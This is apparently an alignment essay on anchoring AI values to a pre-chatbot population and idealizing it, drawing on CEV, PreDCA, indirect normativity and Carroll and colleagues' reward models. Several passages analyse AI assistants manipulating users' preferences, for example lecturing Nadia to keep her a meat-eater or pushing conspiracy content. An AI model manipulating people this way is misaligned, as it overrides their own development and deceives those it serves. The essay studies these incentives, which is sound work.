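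The reply is that the AI controls the person only if the person listens. The calculation should take no input from the AI, and the person inside it shouldn't run a copy of that AI or any other dangerous one. This reverses the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, because here the person is in the box and the AI must be kept out.

The reply reduces the danger without removing it. Participants also expect that the people inside would eventually want to reason about the AI in detail in order to control it. They might do so once they understood how to do it safely, but they would have to judge for themselves when that was. I think this protection is weaker than PreDCA's, where the relevant facts about the person were settled before the AI existed and don't depend on anyone's good judgement afterwards. Blackmail is a related worry, since an agent elsewhere might make threats that change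 what the AI does. In another discussion, *an argument against indirect normativity*, a participant who doubts Christiano's approach says that blackmail is a danger for many kinds of AI, whether or not their goals are indirect.

#### Whether the reflection would go well

Another objection compares the proposal to kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a moral question. They might become resentful or mentally ill, and give a wrong answer out of spite. A defender replied that the person would have unlimited computing power, and would probably begin by making a pleasant place to live and creating other people for company. But that person would then have to found a society and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting, with endless entertainment and no deadline. The defender agreed that values might change in other ways,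 because someone who discovered they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the design hides moral choices inside technical ones. For example, hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing hunger is also part of why people sympathize with those who suffer. The designers must settle this and many similar questions before the person begins to reflect, and each decision could change the result over centuries of reflection. They must also choose whose brain to use. The post suggests that simulating many people, possibly everyone, would answer this objection and bring the design closer to CEV. It also warns that the person might settle on a utility function close to the right one but not the same, and a powerful AI that maximizes a slightly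 wrong goal can produce very bad results.

### Scoring an AI by a person's earlier values

Carroll and colleagues leave aside how to find out what a person valued in the past, and ask how an AI would behave if it knew. They describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state can change over time, and the AI's actions can change it. Let R(θ, a) be the score that a person in state θ gives to the AI's action a. (The full version also includes the state of the world.) Two of their objectives look back to a time before the AI's influence:

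- Initial reward: maximize Σₜ R(θ₀, aₜ). The person's state at the start, θ₀, scores every action, however much the person has changed since.
- Natural shifts reward: maximize Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | the AI does nothing) × R(θ, aₜ). The score for each action comes from the state the person would have been in at that time if the AI had done nothing, averaged over the possibilities.

This example shows how they differ. An assistant plans two dinners for Nadia, ten years apart. At first Nadia eats meat and scores steak at 10 and lentils at 4. Left to herself, she becomes a vegetarian before the second dinner and then scores steak at −20 and lentils at 8. At the first dinner, the assistant could also give her a talk about the pleasures of meat, which would keep her a meat-eater. For comparison, the table includes the real-time reward, the rule that the AI followed in Bob's example.

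| Plan | Initial reward | Natural shifts | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, then steak | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Steak, then lentils | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Steak and the talk, then steak | 20 | −10 | 20 |

The real-time assistant gives Nadia the talk, because a lifelong meat-eater is easier to please. The natural-shifts assistant serves lentils at the second dinner and gains nothing from the talk, because its score depends on what Nadia would want if she had never heard it. The initial-reward assistant serves steak to a vegetarian. The talk doesn't affect its score unless the score counts only food she eats. In that case, if a vegetarian Nadia would leave the steak, the assistant scores higher by giving her the talk, which changes her to fit its fixed target.

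Optimizing for a person's initial reward formalizes the idea of freezing their values. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie likes and then trains on those preferences. If Charlie approves of unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

The natural-shifts reward allows for that kind of change, which makes it the more attractive model for an anchor population. It would start with people in November 2022 and serve the values they would have had at each later time in a world without chatbots. However, "the AI does nothing" in the formula refers to one AI, so if other AIs keep talking to Nadia, their influence counts as natural. This proposal would need a comparison with a world in which nobody used any chatbot after the anchor date, and nobody can observe that world.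 Carroll and colleagues also point out that natural change isn't always good, and that an AI with this objective wouldn't aim to help people improve beyond what natural change would bring.

They propose an alternative that doesn't favour any date. A plan is unambiguously desirable if the person, in every state they could end up in, prefers it to the AI doing nothing. If Nadia would otherwise eat bread, which she scores at 0 whatever her views, the best such plan is lentils at both dinners. The meat-eating Nadia scores this plan at 8 and the vegetarian at 16, while any plan with steak brings the vegetarian's total below zero. In Bob's example, ordinary Bob objects to the conspiracy content, so the rule has the AI do nothing, as he wants. But the rule also rejects a plan if the person would object to it in any state the AI could produce, including states that only manipulation would produce.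 It would rule out recommending a science programme that ordinary Bob would enjoy if Bob the conspiracy theorist would hate it. An anchor date avoids this by disregarding the preferences people have in AI-influenced states.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't remove the need for such rules. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible states, a real-time AI that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if the influenced state gives more reward in the long run. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but creates others. An AI that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

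All of these objectives use states that a person could actually reach, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the state people aspire to may not be reachable. The model therefore mostly leaves out idealized people. Its warnings still apply to them, because an AI that serves an idealized Nadia has the same reasons to change the real Nadia.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

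People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a woman called Alice who tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is still intact after Alice has moved around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does.

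Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as it is now:

p(present state | preferences) = Σ p(past | preferences), over every past that ends in the present state

It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely, assuming that Alice chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good and nearly always takes one that is much better than the others.

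Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five toy environments. In one, a toy train runs through the room. A robot penalized for any change to the room immediately breaks the train, because a broken train stays where it is. With the new algorithm, the robot leaves the train running, since it can't infer anything about Alice from the train's exact position. In another environment, a robot with no instructions sees a basket with two apples, infers that Alice wants apples, and starts picking them.

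The algorithm fails when the vase stands far from Alice's route. She would not have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so its survival is no evidence that she does, and the robot breaks it. The robot does avoid the vase when it is unsure where Alice started, because she might have started somewhere that required walking past it.

A record of the world at the anchor date would work as a snapshot, and would include people who never answered a survey. But the far-away vase is a serious problem here. Hardly anyone in 2022 had been able to accept or refuse an AI companion, so the state of the world then contains very little evidence about what people would have wanted from one. The approach is weakest on the questions about AI that an anchor population would most need to answer.

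The date also doesn't settle how far back the evidence goes. The world in 2022 contained railways and borders that people had made a century or more earlier, and the algorithm has to assume how long people have been acting on their surroundings. When Shah and colleagues set this period too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that Alice avoids breaking vases. But it became worse at learning what Alice wanted, since someone who has picked only two apples in a hundred steps can't care much about apples. The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

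The method would be much harder to apply to a society than to a room. The algorithm requires a model of how its environment works, and the researchers wrote the list of relevant features by hand. It also assumes a single person, whereas a city might be full of car parks because its residents wanted to drive or because a few planners wanted them to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as if people had chosen it from all possible states, just as it treats other kinds of feedback, such as rewarding or punishing a robot, as choices. That could make the state of the world easier to combine with other evidence, although nobody chose the world of 2022 as a whole.

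### Which designs supply an anchor, an idealization or both

| Design | Anchor | Idealization |
|---|---|---|
| PreDCA | The AI's precursors, up to the switch-on | Some, because it separates goals from mistakes in pursuing them |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | One person, at the date of the brain data | Centuries of reflection |
| Initial reward | One user, when the designers record the scores | None |
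| Natural shifts | The same user, plus any change that would have happened without the AI | None beyond ordinary change |
| State of the world | Everyone who shaped the world up to the date of the record | None |

Christiano's design comes closest to the full proposal, since it has both a dated starting point and a long period of reflection. But its anchor population is one person, and extending it to everyone would require brain scans from November 2022 that don't exist. Kosoy's PreDCA doesn't need scans, because the AI infers people's programs from its knowledge of the physical world. A combined design could use PreDCA to identify everyone alive on the anchor date. The AI could then have models of those people reflect together, as in CEV, instead of serving the goals they already had.

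The combination would have the problems of both approaches. Kosoy's method would have to recover far more than goals, because two people with the same goals might change their minds for different reasons. The models would also need a setting to reflect in, and every choice about that setting could affect the outcome. The anchor would prevent the AI from changing the people it started with, but it wouldn't guarantee that their reflection went well.

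## Idealizing a past population step by step

Following one person's view through the steps of idealization shows where the procedure is easy and where it becomes guesswork. Ruth, a hypothetical survey respondent, answered calls every week at a helpline for people in distress. When surveyed in 2021 about whether computer programs should ever counsel such people, she answered "never" because she thought a program could only match keywords to stock phrases. Chatbots can now hold long conversations, so part of her reason no longer applies.

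Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation from someone's actual answer. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are. It is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would need long education and argument first, and long if the result would simply baffle them.
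- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow has some spread on bananas.
- Muddle is how far the person contradicts themselves. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not, is muddled.

### From Ruth's answer to her idealized view

| Step | Ruth's view of programs as counsellors | Distance | Spread | Muddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
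| Survey answer | Never | None | None | Hidden |
| More facts | Perhaps, when no volunteer is free | Short | Small | High |
| More arguments | Usually a compromise with conditions | Medium | Moderate | Low |
| Self-knowledge | The compromise, or a firmer refusal | Medium | Larger or smaller | Depends on what she disowns |
| Reflection with others | Anything from a ban to a society without helplines | Medium to long | Large | Unknown |

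Some of the facts Ruth lacked were already true in 2021. Suppose a third of the calls to her helpline went unanswered and she didn't know. If someone showed her the phone records, she would soon agree that a good program might be better than no answer. But the facts could leave her muddled, because a caller reaching a program would upset her as much as a caller reaching nobody.

More time to think could resolve this. Ruth might consider that a program deceives nobody if it tells callers what it is, and that people who find comfort in a program at three in the morning may stop calling other people. She could settle on letting a program take the call if it identifies itself and finds the caller a volunteer by the next day. She would need several evenings of argument to get there, and the order of the arguments could matter. Suppose an AI ran a model of Ruth through them 100 times in different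 orders, and she reached the compromise in 70 runs and stayed opposed in 30. In the philosophical essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks that idealized people's values may well depend on order in this way, since real people's do. For example, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, starts reading Seneca, and ends up with values they would not have developed with a different partner.

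Arbital illustrates self-knowledge with a campaigner against green shoes who changes his mind after seeing a printout of his own emotions, which shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. Ruth's printout might show a fear that nobody would need her on Thursdays. If she wished she were free of that fear, the extrapolation would remove its effect on her view. But her opposition might also come from loyalty to the other volunteers, which she is proud of, so the AI would have to know which motive she would disown.

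This step can reduce or increase spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, millions of their later decisions may depend on the answer.

Reflection with others is the hardest step to predict. Ruth would talk for years with callers, programmers and her sister, who would also be changing. Yudkowsky thinks predicting this accurately is probably impossible, though no more so than predicting one person's development. He would therefore have the AI calculate the spread of possible outcomes. He would also let it leave out influences that people's idealized wishes reject, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

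The AI could act without a single final view from Ruth. In Yudkowsky's scheme, distance and spread weaken an instruction to do something much faster than a warning against it. He imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Suppose Ruth objects in all 100 runs to programs that pose as human volunteers. The AI could act on that objection, but it shouldn't replace volunteers with programs if 70 runs favored doing so. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might suit a pleasant society better than the AI's starting procedure, where they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change.

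If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the AI to call a programmer or shut down safely. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made, he wants it to leave the options open and wait. Waiting works less well with a past anchor, because the Ruth of 2021 will never make up her mind about the 70 and the 30. Today's Ruth could, but if she has used chatbots for years, her decision would bring back the influence that the anchor date excludes.

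### Which later facts Ruth may learn

CEV doesn't ordinarily restrict what people learn. In Arbital's version, they know everything the AI knows. For an anchor population, that knowledge would include every opinion people have formed since the anchor date and everything chatbots have written, so the step that corrects errors would reintroduce AI influence.

If Ruth learns nothing from after 2021, she will still believe that programs only match keywords, and the AI will act on her mistake, as if it had given Fred the empty box. In 1995 the philosopher Don Loeb objected to limiting the relevant information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend, implausibly, on when they lived. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's online outline of this debate, quotes the objection.

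Ruth might be able to learn about a later desire without acquiring it. Yudkowsky draws this distinction in a comment on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88. If Yudkowsky became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat that fact as a reason to give him heroin, and would rather the prospect of acquiring new desires be judged by his present values. Ruth could likewise learn that many people prefer chatbots to helplines and judge that preference by her 2021 values.

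This would solve the problem if an AI could separate Ruth's values from her beliefs. Carlsmith doubts that people divide so neatly and describes their beliefs, values and habits of thought as a jumble. Someone who learns that a billion people do something may start to find it normal without drawing any conclusion from the number, so the choice of facts still matters.

#### Events and science, but not opinions

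One rule would tell the past population about later events and scientific findings but not later opinions. The philosopher David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) offers a reason for this rule, although it addresses a different question. David Enoch had asked why anyone should idealize desires at all. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if people's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be nothing for better desires to be more accurate about. Sobel replies that the purpose is to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like, much as tasters in an ice cream test cleanse their palates and try the flavours in varying order.

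For that purpose, Ruth needs to know how a program responds to a desperate caller and whether callers are safer afterwards, but not what newspaper columnists concluded. Leaving out opinions also does less harm than leaving out facts. With enough time, Ruth or someone else in the anchor population could think of a good argument themselves, but they couldn't work out what happened in 2024 just by thinking.

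Events are hard to separate from opinions, however. The spread of ChatGPT is an event, but it also suggests what people think of it. When callers in a trial rate a program's replies, their ratings are opinions, and the callers may have used chatbots for years. The rule works best for measured outcomes, such as how many callers were alive a year later.

#### Everything, with labels

Another rule would admit everything and label its origin. Ruth could read the callers' ratings with a note that most callers used chatbots daily, or an essay with a note that a chatbot drafted it. She would have more material, including arguments that might take the anchor population a long time to find, and she could discount what she distrusted.

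But labels help only if Ruth knows how much to discount the labeled writing, and people are poor judges of this. Most people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistant didn't think it had affected them. Labels also can't track how users influence non-users, so an accurate label for most recent writing would be "possibly influenced by AI", which would give Ruth very little information.

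#### The anchor population's own standards

The anchor population's own standards of good learning could also be used to choose which ways of learning the extrapolation includes. This fits CEV's requirement that the extrapolation work as people would wish it to. In 2021, Ruth would have trusted a doctor's report or a long talk with a caller, and distrusted an advertisement. By these standards, she might ask to meet people who use chatbots. That would bring AI influence back into the extrapolation, but with her agreement.

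But most people in 2021 had little experience judging long texts written by machines. Ruth probably took fluent, patient writing as a sign that somebody had thought hard about her question, and chatbots easily produce such writing. Carlsmith raises a more general problem. If people's actual attitudes determine the procedure for idealizing them, nothing can correct those attitudes, and some people would choose procedures that settle their beliefs early and shut out new facts. If their idealized attitudes determine the procedure, the definition is circular and almost any procedure qualifies. For example, someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

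#### A check on the conclusions

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a test that could apply to idealized people's conclusions, whatever they have learned. He imagines someone whose fully informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so it would be unreasonable for the actual person to follow. Shemmer therefore requires that a fully informed self give only advice it could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person reasonably trusts.

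Under the test, Ruth could change her mind because programs can now follow a conversation, but not solely because she would prefer a program to her friends after two months with it. In 2021, she would have taken that preference as a warning. The test could therefore exclude AI influence that a rule about facts did not catch.

It would also block some improvements. If Ruth changed for the better in a way nobody she trusted in 2021 could have understood, the change wouldn't count. Shemmer, who is writing about well-being, concludes that even this version of the theory fails to match what people intuitively count as good for them. Even so, the most workable combination seems to be to admit events and findings, label the findings that rest on people's own reports, and apply Shemmer's test to the conclusions. Ruth would then probably reach her compromise, and nothing she learned would persuade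 her to give up on volunteers just because many people today prefer chatbots.

### One person at a time, or everyone together

Yudkowsky wants the people in the extrapolation to grow up together. Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote an alternative that Tarleton proposed in 2010. An AI would extrapolate each person separately, by correcting their factual mistakes and letting them reflect. The extrapolated people would then negotiate a common set of goals.

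A snapshot of a population can support idealizing people separately more easily than idealizing them together. If the AI has a bad model of Ruth's neighbour, separate idealization limits the damage to his part in the negotiation, but when everyone develops together, the error also affects the people he talks to, and then the people they talk to. Surveys, books and online posts from 2021 mostly show what people thought. They contain much less about how people changed one another's minds, which often happened in private conversations that left no record. To model a society over several generations, the AI would also have to assume who meets whom, what schools teach and which newspapers survive, and these assumptions could determine the result.

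But idealizing people separately leaves out the effects of living and talking with others. Ruth would be close to the person in Yudkowsky's padded cell, and so would Christiano's reflecting brain model, at least until it created company for itself. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social life partly because living with others helps to make people kind. Ruth would also never hear a caller explain what the phone calls had meant to him. A compromise would give each person the facts, then let them talk for a limited time in small groups drawn from the anchor population. This would keep the distance short or medium and require less from the snapshot than a whole imagined history would.

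Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe another kind of group, made up of versions of one person. An AI would simulate Ruth from several starting times and along several paths, then let some of these versions vote and trade with one another as a parliament. With a past anchor, all the starting times would have to fall before the anchor date. Including a Ruth from 2011 alongside the Ruth from 2021 would reduce the effect of one unusual year, but the further back the AI went, the fewer records of her it would have.

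Any negotiation also needs a rule for what happens if it fails. One possible rule is to choose a dictator at random from the participants. In a note added to Arbital's entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a danger in this. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the future that the other 99% would create is good. If the good future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, an ordinary person's expected result from a random dictator is

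0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would be better off accepting a deal that gave them nothing, and the 1% could demand the whole future. An anchor date doesn't protect against this, because there were spiteful people in 2021 too. If people reflected together before negotiating, some might lose their spite, but others might become spiteful.

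### Objections to fully informed selves

Philosophers discussed a similar idea long before CEV. On a full information account, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them. Sobel, who later defended idealization against Enoch, criticized these accounts in 1994, as did Connie Rosati in 1995.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that CEV has some protection because it can tolerate some errors. It uses extrapolation to find out what people value, whereas a full information account defines what is good for a person and so has to be right in every case. In an outline, Gwern makes the similar point that Sobel's argument is much weaker if the judge is allowed to make mistakes.

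#### Sobel: too many voices, and lives that one has to live

One of the four objections in Sobel's 1994 paper, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize it, is that a person's informed self would judge differently at different times, and picking one of those times seems arbitrary. Starting from a past population helps slightly, because the aim of excluding AI influence is a reason to start from 2021, but it gives no reason to stop the reflection at any particular point.

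Two of Sobel's objections concern experience. He argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The informed self would therefore have to live a life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that someone who remembers a life from a very different outlook can judge it properly, and he thinks the process might drive them insane.

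This problem is much worse for questions about AI when the idealization starts from a past population. If Ruth can judge life with an AI companion only by living it, she has to spend years with one, and the idealization exposes her to AI influence. If she relies on people who have lived that way, she relies on the opinions that the cutoff date was supposed to exclude. Yudkowsky's heroin example is a partial answer, since the person living a life isn't always the best judge of it. But using the example here favours the outlook of 2021, and an AI companion might have merits that only its users can appreciate.

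The remaining objection is that the informed self, used to a far richer existence, might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone might think they would be after severe brain damage. In his comment, Yudkowsky suggests that this reaction comes from people's tendency to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains. That tendency already makes people's choices inconsistent, so an extrapolation would have to replace it with judgements about outcomes. The idealized Ruth would then see her actual life as something to improve. But with a past anchor, she would also judge people who live with AI now, and she might see their reliance on it as damage even if they don't.

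#### Rosati: an adviser who cares about other things

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. She may then have no more reason to follow that self's wishes than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. Rosati also argues that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, because anyone who could would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one.

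Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, and that whether ordinary people would care about its wishes is an empirical question. Shemmer, by contrast, thinks the argument about conflicting points of view, which he finds in both Sobel and Rosati, succeeds against the usual form of the theory.

Idealizing a past population adds another gap between the adviser and the person advised. The idealized Ruth may care about things that Ruth didn't care about in 2021. Today's Ruth, who has to live with the result, may no longer care about some things she cared about then.

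Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. She herself uses a milder standard, "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. This standard would keep Ruth closer to the person she was, but someone would still have to decide whether information from after 2021 counts as available.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that responds to Rosati, Beaulieu counts a person's ideals among their motivations. An idealization could then draw on what Ruth hoped to become as well as what she wanted in 2021. The snapshot would need to include her hopes, which an opinion survey like the one she answered wouldn't record.

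#### Carlsmith: nobody else can choose for you

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. This larger self can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith what the machines compute, except to say that it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and the larger self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about whether such a self has seen something important or gone wrong, because on the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about his values against which to check the larger self's judgment.

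He thinks idealized selves could still agree on a lot. Few of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those as mistakes. But he concludes that people can't settle what to value just by working out what an idealized self would want. They partly create their values by choosing, and he treats idealized selves as advisers he is free to ignore.

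A past anchor does the most harm here, because the Ruth of 2021 can no longer accept or refuse advice. The AI would act on her idealized view without the choice that Carlsmith considers essential. Today's Ruth could make that choice, and giving her a veto would restore some of it. A veto is safer than a right to give new instructions, because an AI that had influenced her could use it only to block actions. But it could still do harm if a chatbot talked her into blocking a limit on chatbots.

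## Whether idealizing past people recovers moral progress

Ruth's idealized view of helplines corrects a modest mistake, and most of the correction would have made sense to her in 2021. But the moral-progress objection concerns errors that nearly everyone in a society shares and hardly anyone notices. Idealization might remove these errors, and history provides a rough test, because people today know some of the errors of earlier societies.

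### The Greeks and the Americans of 1800

In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks invent a superintelligence and have it pursue what they admire most, glorious deaths in battle. The machine would keep arranging such deaths for as long as it ran, whatever later generations thought. Even if the Greeks had carefully checked their values with their poets, priests and generals, they would have found that sensible people agreed. People in 2022 had much the same reason for confidence in their own values, since other people who had grown up in the same world shared them.

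Suppose the Greeks foresee this and build an AI that acts on their idealized wishes instead. Before switching it on, they check what it would do, find no glorious deaths, and recoil. They may then override the result and lose the improvement. If they refuse to look so that they won't be tempted to override it, they can't catch an ordinary fault in the system, and in Arbital's version of the story that fault turns their world into paperclips.

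Yudkowsky discusses the same dilemma for present-day programmers. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", an unusually tolerant person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that this gives the past a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others would resent federal law for imposing abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between Black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky concludes that something in any good future would horrify people alive now. He doesn't rule out a Last Judge, and thinks a safe design might require one.

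The Americans in this passage see the future without the facts, the arguments or the two centuries of experience in between, so their horror is little evidence of what they would think after idealization. But it counts against Shemmer's test, under which a change has to be justifiable to the earlier person or someone they trusted. The test would have kept an AI from concluding that a Virginia planter's granddaughter could marry a Black man, if nobody the planter trusted in 1800 could have made sense of the idea. A looser test would give the person years of teaching and argument before they had to accept the justification. That would allow more moral progress, and probably more AI influence too.

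### What idealization could correct

Arbital supposes that the Greeks are clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds, and asks what they could tell the AI to do about it. Its answer is that, instead of writing down their favourite goals, they could describe what makes a change of mind valid without saying where it leads. A change counts if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A Greek could accept that description while still expecting such changes to confirm that glorious deaths are good. Arbital rejects three other options. Telling the AI to do what is right doesn't help, because the Greeks would have to say how to compute that. Letting its goals change at random would produce change without improvement. Having it predict what people will believe in a thousand years doesn't work either, because the AI itself will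 affect what they believe, and by then people may have damaged their own brains in pursuit of bliss.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by asking what advice he would want religious terrorists to follow if they were writing a superintelligence and were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Advising them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would refuse, just as he would refuse to adopt theirs. Useful advice has to be general enough that each side would want the other to follow it. He thinks both would settle on extrapolating beyond their present selves and including the whole world in the extrapolation, and he then takes this advice himself.

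Yudkowsky also answers the objection that most people are too nasty for extrapolation to work. He argues that anyone who calls people nasty is comparing them with something nicer, and that the idea of something nicer came from a human mind. Extrapolation works through the part of people that makes such judgements, so a population can contain the means of correcting itself. But he admits that this could fail. If only 20% of people would grow kinder on reflection, he considers it a real possibility that the rest would adopt a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He still refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects that if he chose ten, at least three would be wrong.

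How well the reply works depends on what caused moral progress. Idealization gives people facts, arguments, self-knowledge and the company of others. Idealizing an earlier population should reproduce past moral progress if these caused it, but may not if something else did.

### Possible causes of moral progress

Idealization is most likely to recover moral progress that came from reasoning and information. The political scientists Page and Shapiro argued in 1992 that the public holds sensible opinions and changes them in response to new information. If moral opinions work the same way, an idealized population would change its views as its descendants did, and probably faster, because it would not have to wait for the information to spread.

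Another account attributes moral progress mainly to contact and experience. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice under certain conditions, which later researchers list as equal status, common goals, cooperation and institutional support. Idealization could reproduce this effect only if the people in it met one another under those conditions. Extrapolating each person separately would leave out the contact that, on this account, causes the change.

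Political struggle is harder to reproduce. On this account, people who suffer from an injustice organize, make it hard to maintain and win a change in the law, and most other people then adjust their morals to the new situation. Politicians and other prominent people also matter because much of the public follows them. An idealized population has no strikes, elections or court cases unless the designers include them. It might also lose some improvements, since people who reflect carefully might stop following leaders, including those who happened to be right.

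Wealth and security might matter too, because people find it easier to care about strangers when they have enough to eat and no enemy at the border. The designers could give the reflecting population a comfortable life and tell it that a superintelligence will soon be able to feed everyone, which would remove some motives for cruelty. But people who first learn at fifty that they are safe may not be affected in the same way as people who grew up safe.

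If chance played a large part in past moral change, idealizing past people can't be expected to reproduce it. Yudkowsky accepts that small accidents have large effects, and writes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could alter humanity's future. An accurate extrapolation from 1800 would then show many possible outcomes, including the actual present. It would also be unclear why the actual outcome counts as progress.

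### Abolition

Facts and arguments seem to explain only part of the moral progress on slavery in the United States, because people in 1800 already had many of them. Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery in 1688, and Olaudah Equiano had published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. A planter who bought and sold people knew a great deal about how they lived. More information would have corrected the false beliefs about racial inferiority that supported slavery, but a planter could have given up those beliefs and still wanted the profits from slavery.

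Self-knowledge would have helped more in some cases. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in his book *Notes on the State of Virginia*, but he enslaved hundreds of people during his life. He resembles Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants to kill Steve while believing that hatred never justifies killing. An idealized Jefferson who lived by his own principles would have freed the people he held. But the same book proposes sending freed people elsewhere, because Jefferson didn't think Black and white Americans could live together. So following his own principles would have led him to abolition much more reliably than to equality.

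The result also depends on whose values are extrapolated. About one in six Americans was enslaved in 1800, and they didn't need idealization to oppose slavery. Extrapolating from voters alone would have counted their wishes only through voters' sympathy, while extrapolating from everyone would have included their strong and clear opposition from the start. Part of what people now call moral progress was counting wishes that already existed, and extrapolating from everyone alive makes that part much easier to recover.

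CEV would still not have guaranteed abolition, because it doesn't act when people strongly disagree. Yudkowsky would discount muddled opposition such as Jefferson's. But a planter who had reflected for years and still wanted to own people wouldn't be muddled. Enough such planters might have kept the AI from acting, whereas the war that ended slavery in 1865 didn't require their agreement.

Arbital describes a procedure that could deal with enslavers. An AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate the project's contributors, who could only accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people would ignore others' welfare if they held unchecked power. Enslavers did hold nearly unchecked power, so their conduct is close to a direct test of whether parts of them would do this. But the contributors decide whether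 the AI uses this fallback, and an American project in 1800 would probably have had slaveholders among its contributors.

The anchor population of 2022 would include everyone alive at the time, so it is better placed to recover moral progress than an electorate in 1800. Its blind spots are more likely to concern beings whose own wishes wouldn't be extrapolated, such as animals. Arbital argues that most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected could decide the outcome. That seems right if there are enough objectors and everyone else has only a weak wish to continue. The argument doesn't help with an error that nobody in 2022 would object to, even after long reflection.

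### Whether people change or new people replace them

A society's average opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with other views take their place. Researchers try to separate these causes. Suppose a tenth of a country's adults die in a decade and an equal number come of age. A ban on interracial marriage had the support of 40% of those who died and has the support of 10% of the newcomers. If nobody else changes their mind, support falls by 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. If surveys show a fall of 8 points, people who changed their minds account for the other 5.

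Idealization starts from the values of people alive at a given time. If most moral progress has come from cohort replacement, with younger generations taking the place of older ones, then the older generations mostly weren't persuaded while they lived. To recover that progress, they would have to change their minds under idealized reflection.

The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage in 1967. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults still supported a law against such marriages, according to Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a national survey, dropped the question. The law changed well before many people's opinions did, which fits the account in which opinion follows institutions.

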